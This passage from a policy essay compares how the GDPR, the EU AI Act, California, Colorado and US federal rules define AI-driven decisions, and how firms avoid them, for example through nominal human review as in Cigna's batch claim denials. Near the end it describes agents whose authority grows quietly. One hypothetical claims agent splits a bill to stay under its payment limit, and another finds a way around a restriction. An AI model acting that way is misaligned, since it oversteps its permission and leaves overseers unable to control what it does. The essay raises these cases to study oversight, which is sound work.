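The ruling does not define how much reliance counts as "strong". Suppose 100 applicants score below a certain level. One lender refuses 98 of them, while another checks their income and rent and refuses 55. SCHUFA does the same calculation for both lenders, but its score is almost certainly a decision in the first case and may not be in the second. The agency's duties therefore depend on how lenders use its scores.

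### Europe's list of uses

The AI Act avoids this difficulty by classifying a system by its intended purpose. Annex III names eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, and lists specific uses within each. A system intended for one of those uses is "high-risk", and its provider (the Act's term for the developer) must manage its risks, test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning someone competent to supervise. A separate rule covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks.

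The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) say that adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, because the reviewer does not change the system's purpose. The provider also has to classify the system before selling it or putting it into service, so a regulator need not wait to see how much a particular customer relies on it. Mondaq notes that credit scoring is on the list even when a third party supplies the score, so an agency like SCHUFA could not avoid the rules by arguing that the lender makes the decision.

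A provider can still exempt a listed system if the system only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work a person has already completed,
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter, or
- performs a preparatory task before the assessment begins.

The last exemption is the most tempting to claim, because a company could describe almost any recommendation as preparation for a human decision. Under the draft guidelines, a system that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance may be preparatory because it does not evaluate anyone's case, but a system that recommends whether to grant the benefit is not. Sorting documents into "identity" and "travel" folders can also qualify for an exemption, but labelling them "useful" and "less useful" does not, because the labels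 may steer the officer's judgement.

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies for an exemption, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reverse the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

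The guidelines also cover systems built from several parts. An employer might use one component to extract skills from CVs, a second to compare those skills with the vacancy and a third to sort the results. The first might be exempt by itself, but the European Commission would assess all three together because they jointly influence who gets an interview. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked actions.

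Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic let its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and sold metal cubes below cost. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The agent had wide authority and used it badly, but running a vending machine is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses.

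These rules are not yet in force. The Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Legislators had decided which decisions to cover long before anyone had worked out in detail how a system would comply.

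### General-purpose systems

A list of intended uses works best for software with one purpose. A general-purpose assistant can draft a poem or rank job applicants, and its developer may have neither planned for it to rank applicants nor ruled that out. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. This would apply particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

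Excluding a use in the terms of service may not be enough to keep a system from being classified as high-risk. If the terms forbid recruitment but the provider's advertisements show recruiters using the product, the system is still high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers mention human resources or legal research in their marketing, and thinks the requirement for consistent exclusions may be hard to meet.

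Under this interpretation, a decision-based rule also depends on capability. As a model becomes able to do more of the listed tasks, its provider has more uses to exclude, even if no customer has yet delegated any of them. A provider that consistently excludes these uses can pass the responsibility to the customer. For example, an employer that sets up an ordinary assistant to rank applicants changes the assistant's purpose and takes on the provider's duties, although it may know little about how the model works.

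The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. As of early December, that version did not appear to be out.

### Three American tests

California's rules, like Article 22, exempt systems when a human is sufficiently involved in the decision, but they define that involvement more precisely. The state's privacy agency completed the rules in September 2025, and businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review takes a system outside this definition only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output,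 analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, so human review would have exempted far fewer systems.

Colorado took almost the opposite approach. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending one of them. The law applies even if a person makes the final decision.

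In Colorado, human review is a remedy after the decision. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the system's part in it. The person can then correct factual errors in their data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, look at the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

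In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate, set out a test for their use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees it. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, but an agency can show that a particular system does not meet the definition. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements.

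| Test | Decisions that count | Human involvement that takes a system out | Who bears the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR Article 22** | Those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | A meaningful human decision, unless it draws strongly on an automated score | The organisation that decides, which may be the one that produces the score | A legal ground for automating; usually human intervention and a chance to contest |
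| **EU AI Act, Annex III** | Listed uses in eight areas | None by itself; the system's task must be narrow, preparatory or otherwise exempt | Mainly the provider, with lighter duties for the deployer | Risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight |
| **California** | Providing or denying finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | A reviewer who understands the output, weighs other information and can change the decision | The business using the system | Risk assessment, advance notice, information on request, and an opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal |
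| **Colorado** | Access to, or important terms of, education, work, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and public services | None by itself; the output must be trivial or not affect the outcome | The deployer, with documentation from the developer | Notice, explanation of adverse outcomes, data correction and human review |
| **OMB M-25-21** | Federal decisions and actions with significant effects on rights or safety | None by itself; the output must not be a principal basis | The federal agency | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, trained oversight and appeals |

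Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job. A system ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20. Nobody reads the other 480, so California's rules cover those rejections. If the recruiter instead reads all 500, weighs each CV alongside the ranking and can depart from it, California's rules don't cover the system. It would still be high-risk in Europe, because its purpose is to rank candidates, and Colorado's law would still apply if the ranking affected who got an interview.

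At five minutes each, 500 applications take almost 42 hours to read. An employer who qualifies for California's exemption by having recruiters read every application therefore loses much of the time the system was meant to save, which gives employers an incentive to review applications only nominally. The Colorado and EU rules remove that incentive, but they also cover employers whose recruiters do read everything.

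### The case for starting with the decision

Advocates of this approach want the law to regulate how people use AI. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that Congress should regulate specific uses of AI rather than "the technology itself". Matt Perault, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the same argument in a 2025 article, *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Both organisations stand to gain from rules that put more of the compliance work on AI's users, since IBM develops models and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that do. But the British government made a similar argument in its 2023 white paper on AI, and proposed to rely on each industry's existing regulators.

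Those regulators often know the harm well. A law from the 1970s already requires American lenders to give people reasons for refusing them credit, so Colorado's legislators could let a lender use the federal notice to meet the state's new requirement if it contains the same information. A medical regulator knows what a wrong dose does to a patient, and can ask whether a system prevents wrong doses without deciding how intelligent the system is.

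Decision-based rules also place duties on the organization that delegates the decision. An employer can tell a rejected applicant why it turned her down and can reopen her case, while the model's developer can do neither. These rules exempt firms that have not delegated the decision, like the insurance office that only drafts letters.

The strongest argument for rules based on delegated decisions is that they last. The EU restricted certain fully automated decisions in its 1995 data protection directive, when credit scores were among the most sophisticated examples. Article 22 of the GDPR kept the idea, and the Court of Justice could apply it to the credit agency SCHUFA in 2023 without considering what kind of algorithm the agency used. By contrast, efficient training methods have let capable models fall below California's computing threshold over a much shorter period.

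Durable wording has not, however, kept these laws from being repealed or delayed. Colorado repealed its first law before it applied to any decision, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules by well over a year. In both places, the definition of a decision changed less than the duties attached to it.

### How far "decision" can stretch

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the most direct objection. They accept that impact assessments may be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loan applications or health claims, but they worry about rules that also cover the small choices leading up to such a decision. They read the definition of a decision in Texas's HB 1709 as including those choices. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed bills with the same basic framework.

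Their main example is an employer that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. The employer might have had to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan just for posting it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business, although they say the bill exempted companies that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The problem is still real for larger employers, which would have had to rely on a court to find the bill's literal meaning absurd.

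Newer definitions treat hiring quite differently. The table applies Colorado's law and the EU's draft guidelines to six ways an employer might use AI.

| Use in hiring | Colorado | EU draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Write a job description from requirements a recruiter has set | outside | exempt |
| Write a job description and choose the required qualifications | probably outside | high-risk |
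| Show the advertisement to selected social media users | outside | high-risk |
| Convert CVs to a common format | outside | exempt |
| Rank applicants | covered | high-risk |
| Score applicants' interview answers to decide who advances | covered | high-risk |

Colorado's law addresses both of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples. It excludes advertising by name. It also covers only technology that processes personal data and influences a decision about a particular person, so it normally doesn't cover a tool that writes job descriptions. A legislator can therefore regulate automated hiring without regulating every use of software in a personnel department.

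European legislators chose to cover the social media example, a result that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mistake in the Texas bill. The EU's Annex III expressly includes targeted job advertisements. The draft guidelines exclude general publicity for an employer and advertisements shown to everyone who visits a nursing website. A system that selects people by a genuine requirement of the job may also be excluded. A system that selects social media users by age, background and browsing habits is high-risk, but most of the resulting duties fall on its provider. An employer that only buys the advertisement would have far less to do than under HB 1709.

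### What narrower definitions leave out

European legislators had a reason to include these advertisements, which can skew hiring before anyone applies. Suppose a platform shows a warehouse job to 9,000 men and 1,000 women, and 2% of each group apply. The employer receives 180 applications from men and 20 from women. Even if its screening system treats every applicant identically, about 90% of the people it hires will be men. Colorado's law covers the screening but not the advertising, which caused the imbalance. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but women who never saw the advertisement have little reason to suspect discrimination.

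Letting a model choose a job's qualifications raises a similar problem. If a model learns from a company's past hires and makes a university degree a requirement for a routine job, it excludes people before they can apply. Under the EU's guidelines, a tool is high-risk if it chooses the requirements but exempt if a person has chosen them. That distinction is sensible, although the employer may have to record who suggested each requirement to prove which category its tool falls into.

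Colorado narrowed the duties as well as the definition. The new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). A rejected applicant will receive an explanation, but employers don't have to check in advance whether their systems reject one group more often than another. A single explanation rarely reveals such a pattern, because each rejection can look reasonable on its own.

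Only the Colorado attorney general can enforce the law's notice and review duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and a developer and deployer cannot use a contract to shift liability for their own part in the discrimination onto each other.

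Texas went further with the AI law it enacted in June 2025, after HB 1709 had failed. Among other things, the law forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The intent requirement almost completely solves the breadth problem, but it excludes employers whose systems discriminate by accident, which is mainly what impact assessments are meant to prevent.

Colorado makes a smaller compromise for general-purpose assistants. A chatbot is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. A developer that describes its product as useful for any task might qualify in Colorado but fail the EU's stricter test. An employer that used the chatbot to rank applicants anyway would probably lose the exemption, because it would then intend the chatbot for a consequential decision.

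These drafting choices do not fully answer Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection. They argue that deployers would have to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find hard, and that companies may respond by leaving every choice about AI to senior management. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies gain most from a general-purpose technology when many people experiment with it. Colorado requires developers to give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations, which should help deployers with the technical questions. It does less to help a shop manager who has to ask the legal department before trying something new.

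Under these definitions, Colorado's courts will no longer have to ask whether posting an advertisement is a decision, but they may have to ask whether a ranking open on a recruiter's second screen was a "non-de minimis" factor in the recruiter's decision. The attorney general can issue examples and presumptions to make this easier, but someone will still need evidence of how the recruiter used the ranking.

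Exemptions for whole industries can matter more than these definitions. Colorado's law covers healthcare but exempts most hospitals and doctors already covered by federal health privacy law, except for their decisions about employment and some about financial assistance. The hospital with the discharge system would mostly have to give its patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

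These rules leave gaps when the insurance office lets a system cancel household policies. In the EU, Article 22 would apply if nobody meaningfully reviewed the cancellations, because ending a contract has legal effects. The AI Act's high-risk list would not apply, because its insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. California left insurance out of its significant decisions. Colorado included it, but treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate law on unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. A customer who loses her cover because the system misread a payment record has not necessarily suffered discrimination, so her right to an explanation depends mostly on where she lives and on insurance rules written long before AI systems made these decisions.

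## How are decision-based rules avoided?

A firm can avoid some of these rules by having an employee approve what the system has already decided. The insurance office could have its system draw up a list of 400 cancellations each night and have a manager press "approve" in the morning. If she never opens the files, she has only formal authority over the cancellations. The same customers lose their policies as before, but the office is now exempt because a manager spent a few seconds approving the list.

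An office can avoid a decision-based rule without planning to. A manager who finds no mistakes in the first few hundred files may stop checking the recommendations, and the office's records will look the same as if the checks had continued. The best-documented cases involve systems older and simpler than today's language models, but they are still relevant because this kind of avoidance depends on how the reviewer works, whatever software produced the recommendation.

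### Employers who judge their own coverage

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports that legislators narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, employers can therefore properly say the law does not cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role.

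An employer's stated weights may reveal little about how much its software affects the outcome. Suppose an employer marks candidates out of 100 on three criteria, giving 30% of the weight to a software score and 35% each to an interview and references. If interview marks run only from 70 to 74 and reference marks from 80 to 82, those two criteria together can separate candidates by at most 2.1 points in the weighted total. Software scores that run from 20 to 95 can separate them by up to 22.5 points, so the software score determines who ranks higher in almost every comparison.

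*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how employers responded to the law. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes each. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have emailed their notices to applicants or decided that the law did not cover them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many are required to. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two employers could use identical models and have different duties, depending on how much influence each gave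 the model.

The few published audits reported impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Only 9 of the 386 ratios fell below 0.8, which American regulators commonly treat as a warning sign. But in a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Some of them had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a financial reason to do this, because Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad results could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

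The study sampled employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the rest of the job market. But a broader search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits.

The city did little to check employers' judgements. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of which never reached the department. That is a serious weakness in a system that relies on complaints, particularly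 as a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so the Comptroller's comparison cannot show how many others wrongly decided that they were exempt. The department has since agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This could help with the harder problem, because an inspector watching a recruiter work can see whether the recruiter ever opens the low-ranked applications.

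### A doctor's signature on every denial

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared each procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged any combination not on an approved list. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors didn't open the patients' files, and one doctor recalled submitting 50 denials in ten seconds.

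According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 80 doctors over those two months.

The important decisions came earlier, when officials chose what to put on the list. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, for which it had been paying every claim without review. It estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, and it went ahead. A regulator who looked only at individual claims would have found a doctor's signature on each one and missed the decision to add the test to the list, which determined the outcome.

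Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. Nicholas van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Few people would go to that much trouble over $350, so a low appeal rate is poor evidence that the original decisions were right.

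Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them. It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than a language model, so a law that defined AI narrowly might not cover it, even though a list can settle a patient's claim as firmly as a model can.

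More than three years after the investigation, no court has decided whether these reviews were lawful. Patients in California sued Cigna in federal court in 2023. They allege that its doctors denied claims "en masse without meaningful medical review", according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The judge dismissed some of their claims in March 2025. By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

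UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over an algorithm called nH Predict. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, writes that the case has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to turn over internal information. Litigation can therefore uncover evidence of nominal review, but years after patients have paid the bills.

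### When a reviewer protects the system

Cigna's denial letters named a doctor, and van Terheyden first suspected that this doctor had been careless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and fairness at the University of Michigan, argues more generally that human review can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable.

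His argument starts with the loophole in rules about "solely automated" decisions, but he thinks sincere attempts at oversight often fail too, because the evidence suggests that people are poor at supervising algorithms. Officials who assume that a reviewer will catch errors may adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision, even if that employee had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

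Green doubts that it helps to insist that reviewers use their discretion and override the system when they disagree, because permission to override recommendations does not enable reviewers to tell which ones are wrong. They may reverse good recommendations and leave bad ones alone. He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal.

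Green drew on research into risk scores and other tools that predate today's language models. That research does not establish how often a reviewer would correct a current model, which can give reasons for its recommendations. Those reasons might expose a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing. One of Green's concerns does not depend on the technology. He was still saying in 2025 that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted in Hindi, 2025).

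Policymakers have meanwhile continued to rely on human review. In May 2026, Spatola wrote in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review was quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, in both the White House's policy framework and new state legislation.

Human review can still be useful. In van Terheyden's case, an outside doctor with no stake in Cigna's savings read the record and corrected the mistake. Green's argument is most convincing as a claim that organisations relying on a reviewer to make their systems safe should have to show that the reviewer catches errors.

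### A driver who has to supervise

A company can also avoid a rule by describing a system as an assistant. California's rules for autonomous vehicles do not apply to driver-assistance software, even if it does most of the driving, as long as a person must supervise it. Operators of autonomous taxis, however, need state permits. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in August, in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, that Waymo needed regulatory approval to expand its service in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego.

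Tesla benefited from the assistance label while advertising something closer to autonomy. From May 2021 it sold features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and told customers the system was designed to make trips with no action required by the person in the driver's seat. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled this marketing misleading in December 2025 and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the term "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence.

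According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla avoided suspension by dropping the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing, having already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. The remedy brought the advertising into line with the legal category without requiring Tesla to change how much of the driving the software does.

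The same category affects Tesla's taxi service. In early December 2026, the Chinese motoring account 洗车日 (2026) reported in *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* that Tesla was not on California's list of companies with autonomous-vehicle permits. It was carrying passengers in the Bay Area under an ordinary charter licence, as a limousine company would, with a human safety driver in every car. It had served San José's airport since October 2025, unaffected by the state's former restrictions on driverless cars at airports. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so these details are less certain than the DMV's findings.

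Whether this counts as avoidance depends on whether the drivers pay attention. The DMV itself said that the cars in Tesla's advertisements could not operate as autonomous vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The label is accurate if drivers watch the road and can take over in time, but drivers who stop paying attention are reviewers in name only and have very little time to recover. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 87 metres in the three seconds it might take someone to look up and understand what is happening.

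The label costs Tesla more in its taxis than a signature cost Cigna, because Tesla has to put a person in every car. It would need autonomous-vehicle permits to remove that person. In a privately owned car, the owner supervises for free, so Tesla can keep the label indefinitely at almost no cost.

### Dividing the decision or passing it on

Some exemptions depend on how small a system's task is, which gives firms a reason to divide a decision into steps. An employer with 1,000 applicants could use four tools in turn, each of which passes on 70% of the people it receives. Together the tools would reject 760 people whose applications no recruiter had read, but no single tool would reject more than 300, and the employer could describe each as sorting applications before the real assessment. The European Commission's draft guidelines would assess such tools together, but a regulator first has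 to discover that they are connected, which is harder if a different supplier runs each one.

A supplier can avoid the rules even more easily by narrowing a system's stated purpose, for example by calling a ranking tool an "organiser" without changing what recruiters see on the screen. Wright and colleagues found similar wording in New York. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Others said that they did not rely solely on automated tools, although that alone does not exempt them.

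A firm may also leave the decision to a supplier. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but most lease their software from companies that train and maintain the models, and the city has no authority over developers based elsewhere. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the model's training data or inner workings. Some employers published their supplier's report, so the 18 reports in the study included only 13 different ones.

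This is the reverse of the SCHUFA case, in which the supplier argued that its customers made the decisions. If a law binds only one of the two companies, each has a reason to say the other made the decision. Fisher Phillips describes bills in New York's state legislature that would let applicants sue the developers and sellers of hiring tools as well as the employers that use them.

### Testing who really decides

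A law that exempts genuine human decisions needs a way to identify them. Review times are the easiest evidence to collect, and they can expose the worst cases, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a long review proves little, because an employee can leave a file open while doing something else, and a firm that knows the required minimum can program its software to disable the "approve" button until the time is up.

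Regulators might also look at the override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes. A rate close to zero can mean either that the reviewer is not paying attention or that the system is seldom wrong. The table compares two offices that each handle 1,000 cases. For simplicity, neither reviewer changes a correct recommendation.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
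| Wrong recommendations the reviewer corrects | 9 | 9 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Errors that reach customers | 1 | 91 |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 90% | 9% |

The override rate is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer catches. This is 1% × 90% in office A and 10% × 9% in office B. Both equal 0.9%, so a regulator who knows only the override rate cannot tell the offices apart.

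To measure the share of errors each reviewer catches, an inspector plants in each office 50 cases with recommendations known to be wrong, and stops them before they affect a customer. The reviewer in office A should catch about 45, and the reviewer in office B only 4 or 5. Either result could vary by several cases by chance, but the two reviewers are very unlikely to look alike. Dividing the override rate by the share caught gives a rough estimate of the system's error rate, 1% in office A and about 10% in office B.

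Airport security services already test their staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A reviewer may notice a policy cancelled for a customer who has never missed a payment, but overlook one cancelled because the system counted the same missed payment twice. Inspectors also have to vary the errors and keep their timing secret, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

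A minimum override rate would be a bad substitute. If a regulator required 5%, the reviewer in office A would have to override 50 recommendations. Only 10 were wrong, so at least 40 of her overrides would replace a correct decision with a wrong one. This supports Green's doubts about encouraging overrides.

Sampling finished cases instead estimates how many errors reach the public. If an independent expert decided 200 random cases from each office again, she would probably find about 18 mistakes in office B and none in office A. If she checks the facts at their source, she can also catch errors that the system and an attentive reviewer both missed because they used the same faulty records. Sampling is expensive, though, and experts may disagree about cases that call for judgement.

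Legislators can avoid part of the problem by treating a system as having made the decision when people rely heavily on its output, as the Court of Justice did with SCHUFA's scores. A firm then gains little from having a person nominally sign off, much as Spanish and Portuguese banks gained nothing from moving assets into conduits. Someone still has to measure reliance, and a reviewer's frequent agreement with the system does not prove it, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate system.

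One way to measure a recommendation's influence is to have staff decide some cases without seeing it. Suppose a lender's staff refuse 98 of 100 low-scoring applicants when they can see the score. If other staff with the same training refuse only 60 of the same applicants without seeing it, the score has changed at least 38 outcomes. If they refuse 97, the score has made little difference to the number of refusals, and the lender has a good case that its staff make the decisions.

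All of these tests require access to the firm's records and staff, and the firm should not choose which cases the inspector sees. When Wright and colleagues published their study, New York's department had no power to start its own investigations. It had only complaints and published audits to work from, so it could not have run any of these tests on an employer that had decided the law did not apply.

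## What happens when an agent's authority grows quietly?

Scope growth is an increase in what an agent decides, spends or can reach, with or without formal approval. An inspector who tests the reviewers at an insurance office learns who decides its cases at the time of the test. That may have changed six months later, even if the office still runs the same model under the same written policy.

An agent's authority can grow in four ways. Managers may raise a limit, such as the largest payment the agent can make alone. Staff may keep approving the agent's proposals but stop reading them. Engineers may connect the agent to another tool or source of data, letting it do things nobody considered when setting its limits. The agent may also act beyond its permission, for example by finding a way around a restriction.

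A raised limit usually appears in a settings file, and perhaps in the minutes of a meeting. A new connection appears in the IT department's records, where it may look purely technical. An unauthorised action can be found in the agent's activity log if the firm keeps one and somebody reads it, but a lapse in reviewing leaves no record.

### Six times the money with the same model

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, mostly for problems such as cracked windscreens and burst pipes. Its AI agent reads each claim and works out what the insurer owes. If the amount is within a limit, the agent pays it without review. The limit starts at $500, and managers later raise it to $2,000 and then to $10,000. The 500 largest claims always go to a person.

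| Limit | Claims in the newly added band | Average claim in that band | Unreviewed claims a month | Unreviewed payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 6,000 | $250 | 6,000 | $1.5 million |
| $2,000 | 2,500 | $1,000 | 8,500 | $4 million |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | $5,000 | 9,500 | $9 million |

Unreviewed payments grow sixfold, although the number of unreviewed claims grows by less than 60%. The last increase in the agent's authority adds the fewest claims but $5 million in payments, more than the agent was paying in total before. A manager who followed only the share of claims the agent handled alone would see it rise from 60% to 85% to 95%, and at 85% might think there was little left to hand over.

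The managers have a reason to keep raising the limit, because each increase reduces the time staff spend on review. If a claims handler needs six minutes to check a claim, review takes 400 hours a month under the first limit, 150 under the second and 50 under the third. Each increase may also be reasonable on the evidence they have, because an agent that has paid thousands of small claims with few complaints seems ready for larger ones. But a good record on $250 windscreens is weak evidence about $5,000 claims for water damage, which are harder to value and more attractive to fraudsters. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence, because customers who receive too much rarely complain. If the agent pays 2% of the money wrongly, the mistakes amount to $30,000 a month under the first limit and $180,000 under the last.

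The agent's authority could also grow while the limit stayed at $500. If handlers stopped reading the 2,500 claims between $500 and $2,000 before approving them, the agent would in effect decide $4 million of payments a month. If engineers let the agent update customers' bank details, a fraudster who deceived it could redirect payments of any size, including those a person had approved. And if the agent split a $900 repair bill into two payments of $450, it would exceed its permission while every payment stayed within the limit.

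### How people hand over authority

Most of the evidence about this comes from software development, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

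Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, though it acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Such a shift is plausible for software, since a programmer can run the finished code and see whether it works. A claims handler has no equally quick way to test whether a payment was correct, so watching would be a poorer substitute for approval at the insurer.

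The study also gives some evidence that autonomy can grow without a better model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (roughly the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability were the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent or given it more ambitious work, and the product was also improving. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so a regulator who looked only at typical use would have missed the change. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as many new users arrived.

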